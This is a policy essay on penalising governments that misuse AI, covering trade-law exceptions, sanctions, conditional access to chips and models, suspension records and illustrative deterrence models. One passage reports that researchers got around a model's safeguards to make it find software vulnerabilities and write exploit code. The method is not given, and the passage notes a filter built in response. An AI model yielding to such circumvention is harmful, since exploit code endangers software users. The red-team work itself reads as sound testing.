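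The first exception covers measures "necessary" to protect public morals. A WTO panel lets each member define its own morals, but checks that the concern exists in that society. The measure must also be necessary, and it must not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. In 2014 the WTO accepted that Europeans' moral objections to seal hunting could justify a ban on seal products, even though much of the hunting took place abroad. However, it found fault with how the EU applied the ban. Shang and Du argue that objections to the abuse of fundamental rights should qualify too.

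The necessity test is probably the larger obstacle. In 2020 a panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on Chinese goods protected public morals against the theft of technology, because the United States had not shown how taxing those products served that aim. A ban on selling analysis software to a police force that uses it for persecution has an obvious connection to the abuse, unlike a tariff on the same country's furniture. But a government would still have trouble defending the ban if it sold identical software to an ally with the same practices.

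The security exception allows a member to do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests in a war or other "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a panel ruling on Russian limits on goods from Ukraine let members define those interests in good faith but decided for itself whether there was an emergency. Shang and Du thought the repression in Hong Kong would probably qualify, but in December 2022, after they wrote, a panel ruled that it did not. That case concerned American labelling rules for Hong Kong goods. Persecution inside one country is therefore unlikely to meet this test unless it leads to a much wider crisis. An AI-driven attack on a neighbour's power grid would be a far stronger case.

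Shang and Du also suggest a defence under the clause covering members' duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, which they think include protecting human rights. No panel had ruled on the clause when they wrote. Their reading would excuse almost any trade ban that a government linked to human rights, so governments would be safer relying on the clause only when the Security Council has ordered sanctions.

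Losing a case may not matter much to the United States. The WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to work since December 2019, mainly because Washington blocked new appointments. A member can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did in the Hong Kong case. The EU and China have agreed to use a substitute appeal procedure with each other, which makes it harder for either to escape a ruling in the other's favor.

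### A ministry that chooses whom to arrest

Imagine a middle-sized country whose interior ministry runs an AI model over messages, bank records and phone locations. The model ranks opposition organisers by influence, and police arrest the 200 at the top on tax charges. An analyst leaks the ranking, and defence lawyers find that it matches the order of the arrests. The EU, the United States, Britain and Canada agree on a package:

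- **Officials:** asset freezes and travel bans for the minister, the head of the analysis unit and the chief prosecutor.
- **Agencies:** a ban on dealing with the analysis unit and the police branch that made the arrests. The rest of the ministry is exempt because it also issues passports and runs the fire service.
- **Suppliers:** a freeze on the local company that built the system, its owners and its holding company. A foreign reseller gets 30 days to end its contract before it faces the same penalty.
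- **Terms for removal:** the prisoners go free or receive a fair trial, and outside experts confirm that the ministry no longer ranks people by their politics.

The reseller would probably leave first, since it has customers elsewhere and would avoid the penalty by leaving. The minister would suffer if he owned a flat in London or had children at a foreign university, but not if his assets and family were all at home. The local company would lose foreign loans and clients, but the ministry could make up the loss with a larger contract. Some banks would refuse payments to the whole ministry despite the exemption, so citizens living abroad might have trouble paying for passports. Written guidance to banks would reduce this problem but not remove it.

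The ministry could keep the system running while under sanctions. If it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no supplier could switch it off. It could also move the analysts into a new unit, buy spare parts through a trader abroad, and register the company in the name of the owner's cousin. The governments imposing the sanctions would need staff to track these changes and add names every few weeks. A three-year delay like the one over NtechLab's parent company would make the sanctions much weaker.

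The government might also retaliate by banning foreign legislators or arresting local employees of foreign charities. The record of UN targeted sanctions suggests perhaps a one in ten chance that it would abandon the system. It is somewhat more likely to release a few well-known prisoners, particularly if the sanctioning governments privately demanded this before announcing the sanctions. Those governments should not lift the sanctions on the analysis unit in return, because the ministry could arrest the next 200 people on its list.

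## Conditional access to chips, models and markets

Sanctions usually follow an abuse, when the target has often already decided to resist. A group of countries could instead make access to AI a benefit of membership that a government keeps only while it meets the group's standards. The EU's budget conditions work similarly, but Hungary under Orbán lost only money. A government cut off from AI might lose tools that its ministries, hospitals and police use every day.

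### What suppliers can withhold

The United States and its allies could make this threat because they control most of the supply chain. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts their share of its total value above 90 per cent. How soon a government would feel the loss depends on what it imports:

| Import | Who can withhold it | When it hurts | What the importer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | After years | Installed machines, while spare parts last |
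| AI chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea | After months or years | Chips already delivered |
| Rented computing power | Mainly American cloud companies and their government | Within days | Its own data, if it has copies |
| Models used over the internet | The developer and its home government | Within hours | Nothing, unless it has another model |

A ban on new chipmaking machines would make no difference to a government that buys finished chips. It matters mainly for China, which is trying to build every stage of the chip supply chain itself.

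A chip embargo stops deliveries at once, but the chips already in the country keep working. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, points out that chips break down with use and become obsolete. An embargoed country's stock would therefore lose its value over several years. That loss would not worry a ruler who needs AI only for a month of emergency rule, though it would worry one who plans to govern for decades.

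A government that rents computing power is easier to cut off, even if the data centre is on its own territory. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, wherever the servers are. The US government could therefore order an American company to cut off customers of its data centre in Nairobi.

Developers can cut off access to a model even faster if they run it on their own servers. But they cannot recall the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) once a customer has a copy. Suppliers who want to keep their leverage should therefore sell access to models and computing power, and be more reluctant to hand over weights or chips.

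### The American suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites a source who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to do it.

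Few institutions can have come to depend on Fable 5, which was three days old, even though Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's older models also stayed available. The most likely victims were companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model, a risk that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients about. The law firm called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

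The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person.

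It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology was transferred. A bill pending in Congress in June would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and receive an answer but never see the weights or the source code. The government might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy, but its regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

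The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. Anthropic gives the more detailed account of the evidence, but it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

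On 26 June the department let selected organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more requests that are harmless. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

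While the suspension was in force, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the department to ask what evidence it had, what criteria it would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A response regime should answer these questions in advance. The directive had a trigger and a measure, but one department judged the evidence in private and published no terms for ending the measure. Users abroad could not have avoided losing access, because the order was unrelated to how their governments behaved.

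### Three proposals for shared rules

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making access depend on a certificate. It would work like this:

1. An International AI Organization agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies the country as a whole, not individual companies.
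3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also stop exporting chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries.
5. To keep its own certificate, each country may have to write these trade bans into its own law.

The last step is the most original. Governments often fail to punish an offender because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a country that lost its certificate would be penalized automatically, and governments would have to act together to block the penalty. Any government that kept trading with that country would risk losing its own certificate.

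Aviation offers a partial precedent for conditional access. The UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States runs its own checks against the same standards. If a country fails the American check, the US regulator can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. But a country with a large market could wreck a similar scheme for AI by leaving. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one such departure could set off others, because the remaining members would have less to offer and more trade to lose.

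O'Keefe proposes a similar club, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits with poorer countries, and stop outsiders from acquiring high-risk systems. In return, they might receive cheap access to models, reserved computing power or cash. The club could expel a member that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier chips and software. But a government might collect its benefits, leave, and keep the chips and weights. Providing computing power on servers abroad would be safer, but the recipient might resent how easily it could be cut off.

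The strictest of the three proposals also comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and supervise those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also keep any group of more than 16 of Nvidia's leading H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. A group of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

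Countries that joined would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Citizens of member states could not work on forbidden research anywhere. If a country tried to build the forbidden AI, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

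A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. On paper, this addresses the risk that a member could leave and keep what it has received. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, as an example of how to treat a country that rejects such an agreement, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons despite those sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

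### Adapting the proposals to government misuse

All three proposals aim mainly to prevent dangerous development, so a government could fully meet their safety standards and still use the resulting model to choose whom to arrest. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because they expect agreement on these systems to take longer. That may be the right choice for a first safety treaty, but it leaves out many of the systems a persecuting government would use. O'Keefe includes governments' own systems, but warns that states may be less willing to regulate these than to regulate their private companies.

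The technical thresholds are also set at the wrong level. If a country's 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 40 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), they produce 20 billion tokens a day. A model with 30 billion parameters needs roughly 60 billion operations to read one token, so reading every message would take about 14 quadrillion operations a second. Around 35 H100s could do this at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

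Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips, so a smaller one that a government used to read private messages would escape notice. If it had more than 16 chips, it would exceed MIRI's limit, but the inspectors under MIRI's plan would be looking for forbidden training. They could mistake running a finished model on private messages for an approved use.

To cover government misuse, the standards would have to apply to the police, the security services and the armed forces. The trigger would have to be conduct that outsiders can verify, such as a coup or mass detention without trial. An accused government should not vote on its own certificate. That rule would be hard to add to MIRI's proposal, in which the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council.

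The penalty would also need to start with the agencies responsible, because a hospital's AI does not become dangerous when the police misuse theirs. Cutting off a whole country makes sense if any large data centre might produce a catastrophe.

The United States has already designed a system of graded access to AI chips, though it did not grade countries by their conduct. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that could not buy the chips, and a large middle group. A close ally could have persecuted a minority and stayed in the top group, and good governance and respect for rights would not have been enough to move a country up from the middle group. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

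### When the threat of exclusion deters

A government that cares only about costs and benefits will comply if

p × V > G

where V is the value of the access it would lose, p is the chance of losing it, and G is what it expects to gain from misuse. V depends on how long the exclusion would last and on what the government could buy or build instead.

All the numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. The first country imports nearly all its AI, which is worth $10 billion a year to it. It could replace a fifth of this from other sources, so exclusion would cost it $8 billion a year, or $24 billion over three years. The second country makes most of its own AI and would lose only foreign components and services, worth $20 billion a year. The third column assumes that other countries also close their markets to the second country's AI companies, which would cost it another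 $100 billion a year.

| | Importer | Producer | Producer also excluded from markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, over three years | $24bn | $60bn | $360bn |
| G | $8bn | $40bn | $40bn |
| Chance of exclusion needed to deter | 33% | 67% | 11% |
| Assumed chance of exclusion | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| p × V | $12bn | $3bn | $18bn |
| Deterred? | Yes | No | No |

The producer has more to lose in dollars than the importer, but the threat against it is weaker because its suppliers are unlikely to carry it out. Import bans like those Trager and colleagues propose would help a great deal, since a country that needs no foreign chips may still need foreign customers. In this case, though, they would not be enough unless the chance of exclusion at least doubled. A ban covering more trade would also cost the countries imposing it more, making them less likely to go through with it.

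The formula treats the government and the country as one, but a ruler may keep the gains from misuse and leave the losses to everyone else. If the importer's ruler felt only a quarter of the country's loss, V would be $6 billion to him, so even certain exclusion would not outweigh an $8 billion gain from misuse. A ruler who expects to go to prison if he loses power may value misuse at far more than that, and then no realistic threat to cut off the country's AI supply will deter him.

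Compliance must also protect the government from exclusion. Let q be the chance that it loses access even though it behaves well. The threat then works only if

(p − q) × V > G

If q is 20 per cent, the importer's expected penalty for misuse falls from $12 billion to $7.2 billion, which is less than the $8 billion it would gain. Arbitrary suspensions therefore weaken deterrence. The short suspension in June 2026 gave foreign governments reason to think that q is above zero for American models, though one case is not enough to estimate it.

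### What dependent countries can do

The Atlantic Council's analysis of the suspension considers four ways African governments could protect themselves. They could require AI companies to set up regional headquarters and run their models locally, though a broad American order could still apply to those companies. They could buy from China, but that would replace one dependence with another. They could build shared African computing power and research, which might take five to ten years. Or they could negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or a smaller regional organisation.

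The Atlantic Council considers collective negotiation the most urgent option because no other could work on the same timescale as American decisions. It compares the situation with the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and foreign customers often got deliberately weakened products. Open-source alternatives, commercial demand and pressure from Europe eventually undermined the controls. The EU secured better terms for its members first, and African countries benefited later from a settlement they had not shaped.

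A Chinese supplier or a national data centre would protect a country from an unfair American suspension, but would also protect a government that deserved one. Negotiation could avoid this problem. Importing countries might agree to lose access after persecution or a coup, in return for notice, published evidence and a right of appeal. Such an agreement would reduce q without reducing V, making the threat fairer and more effective.

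The countries that supply essential parts have a stronger position. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could demand similar guarantees in return for their cooperation, and might even agree to make supply decisions jointly. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members. He does not explain why the United States would accept such limits, but it cannot run an effective chip embargo without these countries.

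The United States has reasons to keep its partners dependent on American AI. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. The offer can be attractive. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January, and credits AI with achieving what decades of diplomacy had not. A framework that can attract both governments would have something valuable to withhold, but it is unclear whether it would expel a strategic partner for persecuting its citizens.

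### Rival suppliers and ordinary users

The most serious objection to exclusion is that it encourages countries to build or buy alternatives. Every country that fears a cut-off is a potential customer for China's chipmakers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China have also disrupted supply chains elsewhere and held back an international framework for AI safety. Critics of the diffusion rule complained that it also limited sales to friendly countries. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that these critics considered the rule unenforceable, and argues that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies.

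MIRI replies that copying the supply chain is extremely difficult and that China's progress has been slow. This reply is strongest if China joins the embargo, as MIRI's agreement assumes. A coalition without China could still withhold the best chips for some years, but it would push customers towards China, the only large alternative supplier.

Conditional access gives countries less reason to look for alternatives than a permanent ban does, because they can avoid exclusion or end it by changing their conduct. China would probably want its own chips either way. Even a fair threat of exclusion encourages some governments to prepare for it, and those planning to misuse AI have the most reason to. A coalition should save exclusion for grave cases, since each use would give other governments another reason to find a supplier outside the coalition.

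A blanket suspension would also take AI away from people who have done nothing wrong, including doctors, small businesses and the journalists investigating the government. It might hurt them more than the security services, which may already have a downloaded model and a stock of chips. Suppliers could instead withdraw access in steps, first closing the accounts of the responsible agencies and then stopping new chip sales to the state, while leaving civilian services running. They could also withdraw only the newest models and leave older ones available, as they were to Anthropic's customers in June. But the police may need only an older model to sort messages.

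Selective suspension also depends on knowing who the users are. In June Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and it would have even more trouble identifying a police analyst who used a private company's account. If suppliers required proof of identity from every customer, the police would be easier to exclude, but suppliers would also hold a record, which the same police would want, of who had asked an AI about protests, lawyers or ways to leave the country.

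## Which offenders are spared, and why

Organisations that promise to defend democracy suspend some members that break the promise but not others. *Credible Commitments?* (2019), by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, provides the broadest evidence on which members escape. It uses data on suspensions worldwide between 1980 and 2010, and on the democratic commitments in the organisations' charters, to examine why only some members that had become less democratic were suspended.

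Organisations were less likely to suspend geopolitically important states, especially those rich in oil. Voting rules and the size of the organisation also mattered, because they can create veto points, where one government or a small group can stop a decision. A single ally can block a suspension that requires a unanimous vote, while blocking one that requires two-thirds takes more than a third of the voters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that a state can often stay in an organisation after breaking its democratic commitments, so joining binds a government less than many scholars had assumed.

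Oil can help a government keep diplomatic support, as in Venezuela's case. From 2005 Venezuela sold oil on cheap credit to much of the Caribbean through the Petrocaribe scheme. When the OAS declared an unconstitutional alteration in Venezuela in 2018, only four countries voted against, including Venezuela itself and two Petrocaribe members, Dominica and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Nigeria had oil too, but the Commonwealth still suspended it in 1995 after its military rulers hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists. However, the main buyers of Nigerian oil ignored Nelson Mandela's call for an embargo, so the country kept its export income. Counting suspensions may therefore understate how much oil protects a government, because oil helps most against penalties that would cost the government money, such as embargoes.

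These results are correlations, and oil-rich or important states differ from others in many ways. Many large oil producers, for instance, were never democracies and so had less democracy to lose. Still, Donno's study of electoral misconduct and Palestini and Martinelli's work on the OAS also found that power and strategic importance affect enforcement.

The two researchers have since extended their data to cover 1914 to 2022. Their 2026 summary for Good Authority, a political science website, reports 387 withdrawals from international organisations and 101 suspensions, including a handful of permanent expulsions. Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities or large losses of democracy and human rights. Organisations were less likely to suspend countries with more economic power, more oil or an alliance with a regional power. Suspensions became more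 common from the late 1990s until 2013 and then declined. The decline does not prove that organisations became more lenient, because a count of suspensions leaves out unpunished violations.

A government's chances of being spared also depend on its region. *Incidences of Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) counts ten suspensions by the African Union and its predecessor between 1991 and 2014, two by the Arab League, one by the Organization of American States (OAS), and none by the EU or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Part of the difference is that Africa had more coups, but the African Union also has a clear trigger for suspension and a 15-member council in which no state has a veto. China belongs to no regional organisation with a democracy clause, and the United States belongs to the OAS, which has rarely acted without its support.

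### What suspended states lose

Governments that leave an international organisation, willingly or not, damage their reputations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade such countries, that other governments are less likely to sign treaties with them, and that they are less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council. One of the book's chapters, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), gives more detailed results for voluntary withdrawal from economic organisations, where the average material losses were limited. A suspension might do more damage because it comes with a public accusation, but suspensions also tend to follow a coup or a massacre that would have frightened investors anyway.

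Suspension seems to do less for a country's institutions. Almost 80 per cent of suspended states return, according to Good Authority, but organisations sometimes readmit them before they have made all the changes demanded. The Arab League, for example, suspended Syria in 2011 for shooting protesters and readmitted it in May 2023, when Bashar al-Assad was still president. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say exit alone rarely brings deep change.

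It is harder to establish whether weak states lose more. The damage to a country's reputation depends on the prior reputations of the country and the organisation, and reputation is not the same as power. But some losses cannot affect the strongest states. A permanent member of the Security Council never has to win election to it, and a government that borrows in its own currency has less to fear from a risk rating than one that must borrow dollars abroad. Weak states therefore probably lose more from the same suspension, and they are also more likely to be suspended.

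Power can protect a government in at least five ways. A powerful state may control the decision on whether to punish it, be hard for others to punish without hurting themselves, retaliate against its accusers, manage without the organisation that would punish it, or hold the evidence against it. The United States has all five advantages, but many states have only one or two.

### The Security Council veto

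A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Permanent members have often ignored this requirement even where it might apply.

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. That October, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, and three abstained. The United States vetoed it, so Nicaragua could not get a Council decision even though the UN's own court had found in its favor on the facts and the law. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington had taken office.

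The veto also protects permanent members from losing their UN membership, because the General Assembly can suspend or expel a country only if the Security Council recommends it. Permanent members can protect friendly governments in the same way. In 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a proposal to expel South Africa over apartheid. The Assembly responded by rejecting the South African delegates' credentials, and they did not take part in its work again until 1994. A large majority can therefore sometimes get around the veto, but the Assembly could exclude South Africa's delegates only from its own meetings, and it has never tried to exclude a permanent member's delegates for breaking the Charter.

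### Antigua's unusable retaliation

A government may win its case against another and still be unable to afford to impose the penalty. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the WTO about American restrictions on foreign online betting. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges found that the United States had not shown that it applied its restrictions equally to foreign and American companies, because one of its laws appeared to let American ones take remote bets on horse races. The United States did not comply with the ruling.

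A WTO member in this position usually retaliates with tariffs. But Antigua bought about half its imports from the United States and took only a tiny share of American exports, so tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans and hardly affected the United States. In 2007 arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and other intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for more than $3.4 billion, and the United States had suggested $500,000.

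The WTO formally authorised the retaliation in January 2013, and Antigua discussed setting up a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners. American trade officials called this piracy and warned that it would drive away foreign investment. Antigua is not known to have retaliated.

A small country that wanted to punish the United States for misusing AI would have a similar problem. It could refuse to buy American models, but that would hurt its own hospitals and companies far more than the developers. Leverage depends on what a country supplies as well as its size, so the Netherlands could do much more damage than Antigua by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines.

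### Sanctions on the criminal court

The target of a penalty may also punish the people who imposed it. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The United States has not joined, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a colleague over an investigation that covered American conduct in Afghanistan.

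President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September, Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and give the alleged American crimes lower priority. He cited the court's limited resources and the gravity of the groups' crimes. He also had reason to fear new sanctions, but outsiders cannot tell whether he did.

Trump authorised new sanctions against International Criminal Court officials in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. By the end of the year, the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble using bank cards even in Europe.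 The court also decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a European product. It did not withdraw the warrants, so the sanctions had not achieved their most obvious aim. But anyone investigating American use of AI would probably depend on American email, cloud storage and payment services, and Guillou's experience could deter them.

Retaliation deters weak governments from imposing sanctions more than it deters strong ones. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, reports that about a fifth of sanctions come from governments or coalitions that are materially weaker than their target, and argues that they run a higher risk of countersanctions. Backing from an international organisation should reduce that risk, because it suggests that other members may join in if the target retaliates and makes the original sanctions look more legitimate. Weak states usually avoid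 sanctioning strong ones, which could distort the comparison, so Mertens corrects for this with a two-stage statistical model and finds support for the argument.

This protection is not easy to get. International organisations are involved in only about a quarter of sanctions, and Mertens cites research showing that countries with larger economies are better at winning their support. The argument also has a limit, since the United States sanctioned the criminal court's officials as individuals even though they acted for an organisation with more than 120 member states.

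### The American withdrawals of 2026

A threat of suspension has little force against a government that is willing to leave. On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. By Good Authority's count, only six of these are formal organisations with member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. But the United States had previously left just 18 such organisations in total, and never more than two in one year.

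The US administration is leaving international organisations in which it has less influence and staying in those where it has the most power to protect itself. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) points out that the list of organisations it is leaving includes those that deal with tropical timber and with lead and zinc, but not the UN as a whole, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

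Weak states can leave too, as Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso left ECOWAS. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, countries whose power is declining are more likely to withdraw, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. But a strong state's departure can do more harm to everyone else. After the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. Other countries may also follow a powerful member out. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017.

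A powerful member can win concessions just by threatening to leave. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, and cancelled the departure once other members had agreed to terms that cut American costs. The Duck of Minerva interview *6+1 Questions* (2026) points out that exit harms the members that stay as well as the one that leaves. An organisation considering whether to suspend the United States would have to weigh that harm, though it might overestimate the danger. Most threats to leave are not carried out, and withdrawals seldom destroy an organisation unless a founding member leaves.

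### Evidence that the offender holds

Foreign cloud companies hold some of the records of a small country that imports AI, while a country that hosts frontier developers can keep most of the evidence at home and order its companies to stay silent. The OPCW received a large archive on Syria's chemical programme only after Assad had fled, and other countries should not expect a similar collapse to give them access to the files of a government that leads in AI.

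### An expected-penalty model

A simple model can combine these advantages. The penalty that a government should expect for misusing AI is

E = a × d × L

where a is the chance that investigators prove the violation, d is the chance that other governments then decide to act, and L is the loss that their measures impose. Those governments will usually act only if

B > K + R

where B is the benefit they expect, such as ending the abuse or deterring the next one, K is what the measures cost them, and R is the retaliation they expect.

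Hiding evidence lowers a. A veto lowers d. Anything that raises K or R also lowers d, because senders usually don't act when they expect to lose by it. L is lower for a state that can manage without foreign technology or membership.

All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose, as before, that losing access to foreign AI for three years would cost a small importer $24 billion and a country that hosts frontier developers $60 billion.

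| | Small importer of AI | Host of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of proof (a) | 70% | 25% |
| Chance of a decision after proof (d) | 70% | 20% |
| Loss imposed (L) | $24bn | $60bn |
| Expected penalty (E) | $11.8bn | $3bn |
| Offender's gain from misuse | $8bn | $40bn |
| Senders' benefit (B) | $5bn | $10bn |
| Senders' own cost (K) | $1bn | $15bn |
| Expected retaliation (R) | $0.5bn | $25bn |

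The importer expects to lose about one and a half times what it gains from misuse, while the host expects to lose less than a tenth of its gain. Other governments would benefit twice as much from stopping the host as from stopping the importer, since the host's misuse is more dangerous, but stopping it would cost them $40 billion. On these numbers they should never act against the host. The remaining 20 per cent allows for governments that act anyway, out of anger or principle or because they misjudge the cost.

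Because the model multiplies the three factors, correcting only one of them achieves little. If investigators were certain to prove the host's misuse, its expected penalty would rise to $12 billion, far below its $40 billion gain. If proof and a decision were both as likely as they are for the importer, the expected penalty would be $29.4 billion, which is still too little because the host makes most of its own AI.

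Other countries could also close their markets to the host's AI companies, raising the loss to $360 billion. With a 70 per cent chance of proof and the original 20 per cent chance of a decision, the expected penalty would then be $50.4 billion, enough to deter the host. But closing markets would also cost the senders more and invite more retaliation. If this reduced the chance of a decision to 5 per cent, the expected penalty would drop to $12.6 billion.

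Among other simplifications, the model treats the senders as one actor, although each may hope the others will bear the burden. It also assumes that proof comes before a decision, but the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites over the Douma attack years before the OPCW named the perpetrator. Governments may act against a rival on weak evidence and do nothing about an ally even when the evidence is strong.

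### Russia as a test case

Russia's treatment since 2022 is the most obvious evidence against the claim that powerful states escape. Russia has nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto, and in 2021 it supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's gas imports. Yet the Council of Europe expelled it within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and many other organisations suspended it or restricted its role. The examples in *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) include the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, the Danube Commission, a nuclear energy agency and a European body for post and telecommunications. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development also cut back their dealings with Russia. Several organisations acted without an explicit rule allowing it, and Buscemi considers whether this was legal.

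Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, depended on the voting rule. The General Assembly can suspend a council member for gross and systematic violations of human rights by two-thirds of the states present and voting, not counting abstentions. On 7 April 2022 it suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members had voted for suspension, so the proposal would have failed under a rule like the OAS's, which requires two-thirds of all members. Before the vote, Russia had warned other governments that it would treat even an abstention as unfriendly, so some of the 58 may have feared retaliation.

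After the vote, Russia announced that it was leaving the Human Rights Council. It stood for election again in October 2023 and lost, with 83 votes. Its attempt to return suggests that it placed some value on the seat, but losing the seat did not change how Russia fought the war.

Russia's power protected it much better against penalties that were more expensive to impose. The day after the invasion began, it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have deplored its aggression. It kept its seat in the UN and in bodies that decide by consensus, such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Western governments did impose very heavy economic sanctions, but the EU did not agree to end all imports of Russian gas until December 2025, and it gave its members until late 2027 to do so. In the model's terms, the cost to Europe delayed the measure that might have hurt Russia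 most.

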